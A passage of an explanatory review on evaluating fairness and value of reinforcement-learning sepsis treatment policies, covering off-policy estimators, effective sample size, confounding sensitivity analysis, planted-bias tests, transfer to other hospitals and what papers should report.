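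Two out of five is a very uncertain estimate, with a 95% interval from 12% to 77%. Searching 30 groups will also turn up some large differences by chance. Al Noman and Hashem sensibly concentrate on groups with at least 100 patients and five deaths. Some differences among these groups are better supported. Four of the larger groups within the "other" ethnicity category, with 24 to 27 deaths each, had false alarm rates from 21% to 37%.

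The study was about predicting death, not choosing treatment, but tests of a treatment policy would have the same shortage of patients. A team should choose a few combinations before looking at the results and report the number of patients in every group, including groups too small to judge.

### Estimating the value of a policy for each group

A team needs off-policy evaluation to judge whether patients would do better under a new policy, because treatment rates don't measure outcomes. This method estimates the new policy's value from data gathered under the clinicians' policy.

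*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. Patient i's weight is the product, over all decisions in the stay, of

π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_clinicians(aₜ|sₜ)

and the policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, Σ wᵢGᵢ / Σ wᵢ. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this the *weighted* version, which has a slight bias but varies less from sample to sample.

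If a policy raises women's vasopressor rate from 40% to 60% in every window and leaves men's treatment unchanged, each window in which a woman got the drug multiplies her weight by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each window without it by 0.4/0.6. After thirteen windows, a woman who always got the drug has a weight of 195, and one who never got it has a weight of 0.005.

When a few patients have most of the weight, the estimate is about as reliable as one from a much smaller sample. The usual measure of this is the *effective sample size*, (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². If decisions in different windows are independent, the effective sample size is only about 234 for the 1,737 women in the test set. For the 2,180 men it is still 2,180, since their treatment has not changed. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the group whose care the policy is meant to improve, and an overall effective sample size would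 not show this.

Policies that recommend only one action in each state are harder to evaluate. If such a policy matches the clinicians in 80% of decisions, it matches all thirteen decisions in 0.8¹³, or 5.5%, of stays. Only about 95 of the 1,737 women would then have a nonzero weight. With mortality near 10%, the estimate of women's survival would depend on nine or ten deaths.

Sun and Tang avoid weights of zero by evaluating a blend that follows the learned policy 90% of the time and the clinicians' estimated habits the other 10%. They also cap the weights. Both steps make the estimate steadier, but the estimated value is for the blend, which is not quite the policy a hospital would use.

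The clinicians' probabilities in the formula come from a behavioural clone, which needs sex as an input if the evaluation compares women and men. In the earlier example, a clone without it gave everyone a 54% chance of the vasopressor, although the true rate for women was 40%. If a team used 54% to evaluate the policy that treats 60% of women, only 46% of women would be treated in each window of the weighted data, so the team would be estimating the value of a different policy.

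*Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that importance sampling can favour a policy that leaves the sickest patients untreated. Suppose 900 mildly ill patients got no vasopressor and 18 died, while 100 critically ill patients all got one and 40 died. A policy that never gives the drug differs from the doctors' decision for every critically ill patient, so all 100 get a weight of zero. Its estimated mortality is 18/900, or 2%, compared with 5.8% under the doctors. If the policy withheld the drug only from critically ill women, the same error would make it look especially good for women.

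*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids these weights. It estimates the value of each action in each state as follows:

1. Start with a guess at the Q-values.
2. For each recorded window, add the reward to the discounted Q-value of the next state, averaged over the actions the new policy might choose there.
3. Train a model to predict these sums from the state and the recorded action.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the model's predictions until they settle.

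The policy's value for women is then the average prediction for women's first states. This method uses every patient's data, but the model has to extrapolate wherever clinicians rarely chose an action. If clinicians rarely gave women a drug, a model trained on everyone will estimate its effect on women mostly from what happened to men.

*Doubly robust* estimation combines the two methods. For a single decision, each patient contributes

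V̂(s) + [π(a|s) / π_clinicians(a|s)] · (r − Q̂(s, a))

where V̂ and Q̂ are a model's predictions and r is the actual result. Suppose the model gives a woman an 85% chance of survival under the new policy, and an 80% chance with the drug she actually got. If she survived and her weight is 1.5, she contributes 0.85 + 1.5 × 0.20, or 1.15. Survivors push the estimate up and deaths pull it down, which corrects the model's errors on average. The correction works if either the model or the clinicians' probabilities are accurate. Over a long stay, though, it uses the same products of ratios as importance sampling, so it can also end up depending on very few people.

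Basu and colleagues' Medicaid study is one of the few to report doubly robust values by racial group, with a sample size and an interval for each. The interval for the 99 Asian members was almost three times as wide as that for the 713 White members. Such a table also needs the value of the care teams' own decisions for each group, because without it readers can't separate what the policy adds from how healthy each group was to begin with.

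### Claims of outperforming clinicians

Several teams have reported sepsis policies that do better than doctors. Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, reported a rise of more than 3% in the recovery rate. They distrusted importance sampling, so they built a simulator from the recorded changes in patients' condition. In the simulator, those changes count as effects of treatment, so it can have the same bias against aggressive treatment that Liu and colleagues found in learned sepsis policies.

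Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, estimated that their policy would greatly reduce mortality among 14,012 patients. They used hourly steps, which give a policy four times as many chances to diverge from the clinicians as the usual four-hour windows do. They also proposed an estimator that reduces variance but adds some bias. Their estimate may be correct, but it depends on modelling choices that the records can't confirm.

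More recently, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) reported unusually full diagnostics for a learned policy in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. They trained a language model to propose doses as clinicians would, then used a second model to choose among eight proposals by their estimated value. The reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. On 500 test patients from MIMIC-III, the doubly robust estimate of the policy's value was 0.214 higher than the clinicians' value (95% confidence interval 0.091 to 0.300). Taken literally, this means deaths would fall from about 15% to about 5%, a startling gain from adjusting the doses of two familiar treatments.

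The effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The interval also leaves out uncertainty from training the models. Fitted Q evaluation showed a gain too, but this only partly confirms the result because the doubly robust estimate uses the same predictions.

Pei and colleagues' control experiment matters even more for fair imitation. They trained an ordinary network to copy the clinicians and evaluated it in the same way. The clinicians' estimated value was +0.67 and the copy's was −0.48, which would mean that about three-quarters of patients died under the copy's policy. That is implausible for a reasonable copy of the doctors. Fitted Q evaluation gave far more plausible values of 0.58 for the copy and 0.57 for the clinicians. The −0.48 estimate had an effective sample size of only 2.5, because small differences from the clinicians'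 estimated probabilities multiply over a stay. A fair clone is also a near-copy of the clinicians, so staying close to their practice doesn't guarantee that such an estimate is reliable.

Sun and Tang found a similar pattern across many policies. Estimated values were close to the maximum of 100 when the effective sample size was small and fell as it grew. Of the 32 importance-sampling results on their test set, 29 had 95% intervals that included the clinicians' value of 94.09. One policy scored 96.88 with an effective sample size of about two.

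A ready-made simulator still has this problem. ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark built from MIMIC-III, sorts patients into 713 states with 25 possible actions in each. Clinicians chose only about an eighth of these state-action pairs often enough for the results to be estimated. By default, the benchmark treats every other action as the average of the well-documented actions in the same state.

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, show how much this rule affects survival rates. Under it, the survival rate is 78.0% for a policy that picks doses at random and 78.2% for the clinicians. If the poorly documented actions instead always lead to death, the random policy's rate drops to 0.8% and the clinicians' to 41.6%.

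Alif and colleagues turn the two rules into bounds. The rule that assumes death gives the lowest value a policy could have, and the averaging rule gives the highest, provided that rare actions aren't better than common ones. One policy certainly beats another only if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. Several policies beat the clinicians under the assumption about rare actions, but none does without it, because the clinicians' upper bound rises to 89.2%. Only 6.6% of the comparisons that involve rare actions then have a definite winner.

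A team could calculate such bounds separately for men and women. If the clinicians seldom gave women a treatment that the fair policy recommends, the women's interval will be wide, and readers will see how little they can conclude from the records.

### Hidden reasons for treatment

All these estimates assume that the record contains every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. No test on the same records can verify this, but a *sensitivity analysis* can show how badly the assumption would have to fail before a conclusion changed.

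In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with the same recorded state, doctors gave 400 a drug, and 8% of those women died. Of the 600 who didn't get the drug, 12% died. This difference doesn't necessarily show that the drug saves lives or that treating more women would be wise, because the doctors may have noticed which women were beyond help and given them the drug less often.

The analysis sets a limit on how far such hidden reasons could have moved any woman's odds of treatment from the odds her record implies. A limit of 1.5 means her true odds differed from those odds by at most a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

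| Limit on the shift in odds | Deaths if all got the drug | Deaths if none did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no hidden reasons) | 8% | 12% |
| 1.2 | 7.2% to 9.0% | 11.2% to 13.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.4% to 10.4% | 10.4% to 14.4% |
| 2 | 5.6% to 12.8% | 9.6% to 16.8% |

At 1.5 the ranges meet, so hidden reasons of that strength could explain all of the apparent benefit. Clinicians can discuss whether bedside signs influence their decisions that strongly. The answer may differ for men and women, so each group needs its own table. The bounds widen quickly over a whole stay, because a shift of 1.2 in each of thirteen windows can change a patient's weight by a factor of up to 1.2¹³, or nearly 11.

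The *E-value* summarizes the same concern in one number, the smallest risk ratio that a hidden factor would need to have with both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it equals RR + √(RR(RR − 1)), or about 2.4 in this example.

A large E-value can be falsely reassuring. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied clot-preventing drugs in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. A learned policy appeared to beat the physicians by 0.0101, on a scale where one grade of disability is worth 0.167. The p-value was 0.0002 and the E-value was 18, which suggested that only a very strong hidden factor could explain the result.

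The reward was flawed because disability three months after a stroke depends heavily on how severe the stroke was, and a model could predict most of the variation from patients' condition on arrival. Rhee subtracted this prediction from each patient's outcome, did the same for early worsening, and retrained and re-evaluated the policy. The gain fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. With disability after one year as the outcome, the gain fell from 0.0133 to slightly below zero. The adjustment may have removed some real benefit, up to about 27% by Rhee's cautious estimate, but adding that back would not restore the original result.

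Comparisons between groups need the same check. If women arrive sicker than men, a reward based on raw survival will mix their condition on arrival with the quality of their treatment.

### Planting a known bias

Nobody knows which decisions in a real record were unfair, so a team can't check directly whether a method corrects the right ones. It can create a case where the answer is known:

1. Start with records, real or simulated, in which men and women get a drug at the same rate, say 60%.
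2. Change a third of the women's treatments to "no treatment", which lowers their rate to 40%.
3. Train the fair method on the altered records.
4. Compare its decisions with the originals.

The fourth step matters because closing the gap doesn't necessarily undo the damage. The next table assumes equal numbers of men and women.

| Policy | Men treated | Women treated | Gap | Average distance from the original rates |
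|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain clone of the altered records | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Clone with a very strong fairness penalty | 50% | 50% | 0 | 10 points |
| Full repair | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The penalised clone scores perfectly on the gap. But its decisions are, on average, no closer to the original ones than those of the clone that learned the prejudice, because it closed half of the women's shortfall by taking treatment from men.

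The planted bias should resemble prejudice, not random noise. For example, the team could remove treatment only from women with moderately low blood pressure, or simulate doctors who wait until women are sicker. The team should also test the reverse case, where women have a recorded medical reason to need less of the drug and a good method would keep the difference in treatment.

If a team relabels a treated woman as untreated in real records, her next blood pressure still reflects the drug she got. The test then misses the delayed harm of undertreatment, and a method that looks at later states may detect the altered rows because those patients improve without a recorded treatment. Even a full correction would only restore the clinicians' original decisions, which may also have been unfair.

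In a simulator, untreated patients get worse, and researchers can calculate each policy's true value for each group. Medkit-Learn, which generates synthetic patient records, lets researchers choose the doctors' policy separately from how patients respond to treatment. Alif and colleagues used another sepsis simulator, in which one simulated physician rarely gives vasopressors even though they can help. Applying that habit only to women would be a good way to plant a bias for testing. Success in a simulator shows that a method can work under the simulator's assumptions, which is useful to know before relying on it with real records, where the policies' true values are unknown.

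### A second hospital and more data

A policy that looks fair at one hospital may depend on that hospital's patients, equipment or practices. Pei and colleagues applied their language model unchanged to 571 intensive-care patients in Beijing but had to retrain the other parts of the system on local data. They also reduced the decision to a choice among five vasopressor levels. The estimated gain over clinicians shrank to 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Choosing doses at random had the same estimated value as the clinicians' care.

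A policy can fail even when it is only moved to another department. The review *Beyond Prediction* (2025) describes an assessment of whether Komorowski and colleagues' sepsis program, trained on intensive-care data, could work in emergency departments. Fewer than 1% of patients there had complete data by the sixth hour, and 49% received no treatment.

Action match is particularly hard to interpret at a second hospital. If it falls for women, the policy may be making mistakes, or the local doctors may have a different prejudice. The team should first audit the second hospital's decisions, then compare the policy's gap with the local doctors' gap.

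When a policy fits a small group badly, the natural response is to pool records from several hospitals. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with models that predict patients' outcomes, using twelve hospitals from eICU, a US intensive-care database. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 local patients, added 1,000 from elsewhere, and measured the change in accuracy for each racial group.

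For Black patients, the best choice of extra data raised accuracy by 4.2 percentage points on average, the median choice raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. At one hospital, adding data from any other source improved predictions for White and Black patients but worsened them in nearly every test on patients classed as "other". Choosing the source with the most patients from the target group didn't reliably help, and neither did choosing the most similar hospital, so a team that adds records to help a small group has to check that they did.

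Some of the individual changes are too small to interpret. In a separate test on MIMIC-IV, adding emergency patients lowered accuracy for Black patients in urgent care by 4.2 points, but the urgent-care data included only 17 Black patients, so the drop corresponds to less than one patient. The inconsistent results across many hospitals are better evidence.

Accuracy improved when the extra data brought the model's average prediction closer to the group's true average. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts far too many or too few deaths can't be accurate. Tan and colleagues also recalibrated the models on 200 held-out patients, and they recommend combining this with careful choice of data. But with the worst choice of data, recalibration helped only White patients, and the average loss for patients classed as "other" grew from 3.4 to 13.0 points. The 200 patients may have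 included too few from small groups to recalibrate the models for those groups.

### Silent running and trials

In *silent running*, a hospital feeds live data to the policy but hides its recommendations from the clinicians. This can reveal problems that don't appear in a cleaned research dataset, such as laboratory results that arrive later for one group. The team can also ask experienced doctors to review cases where the policy's recommendation differed from the treating clinician's decision, with the patient's sex removed from the summary. If reviewers prefer the policy's recommendation more often when it would have given women extra treatment, that is some evidence that the policy is correcting undertreatment. Silent running can't show whether patients would benefit from the policy, because clinicians still decide every treatment.

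A test on clinical records also can't show how clinicians would respond to the policy's recommendations. Suppose a policy recommends a vasopressor for 60% of men and 60% of women. Clinicians follow the advice for 90% of those men but 70% of those women, and never give the drug otherwise. Then 54% of men and 42% of women receive it, a 12-point gap even though the policy recommended it equally often. A hospital has to record what clinicians did with each recommendation and their reasons for rejecting it.

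A randomised trial removes the problem of hidden reasons, because chance decides which patients' clinicians see the recommendations. Randomising whole units may be better than randomising individual patients, because a doctor who learns from the policy's advice on one patient may apply it to the next patient. Randomising units requires more patients, for the same reason that repeated decisions on one person add little information.

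A trial must be very large to compare benefits between groups. If mortality is near 10%, showing that women benefit by two percentage points more than men takes about 25,600 patients, half of them women. Detecting a two-point benefit among women alone takes a quarter as many, because one estimated effect is less uncertain than the difference between two. A smaller trial could still measure treatment rates and rejected recommendations by sex, which takes far fewer patients than comparing deaths.

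The fairness experiments on sepsis and PowerED data used only past records and simulations, so they measure the fairness of recommendations, not of the care patients would receive.

### What a paper should report

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist for clinical reinforcement learning, which includes fitted Q evaluation, an effective sample size of at least 10% of the patients, and a check of the reward. For a fair treatment policy, a paper should report at least the following:

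- the number of patients, decisions and deaths in each group of the test set
- action match for each group, with added and withheld treatments counted separately
- each group's treatment rate under the clinicians and under the policy, with intervals based on whole patients
- the policy's value and the clinicians' value for each group, from at least two methods, with the effective sample size for each group
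- how strong hidden reasons for treatment would have to be to overturn the main result
- how much of a planted bias the method repaired, and whether it left a warranted difference alone
- results from a second hospital, including the local clinicians' own gap
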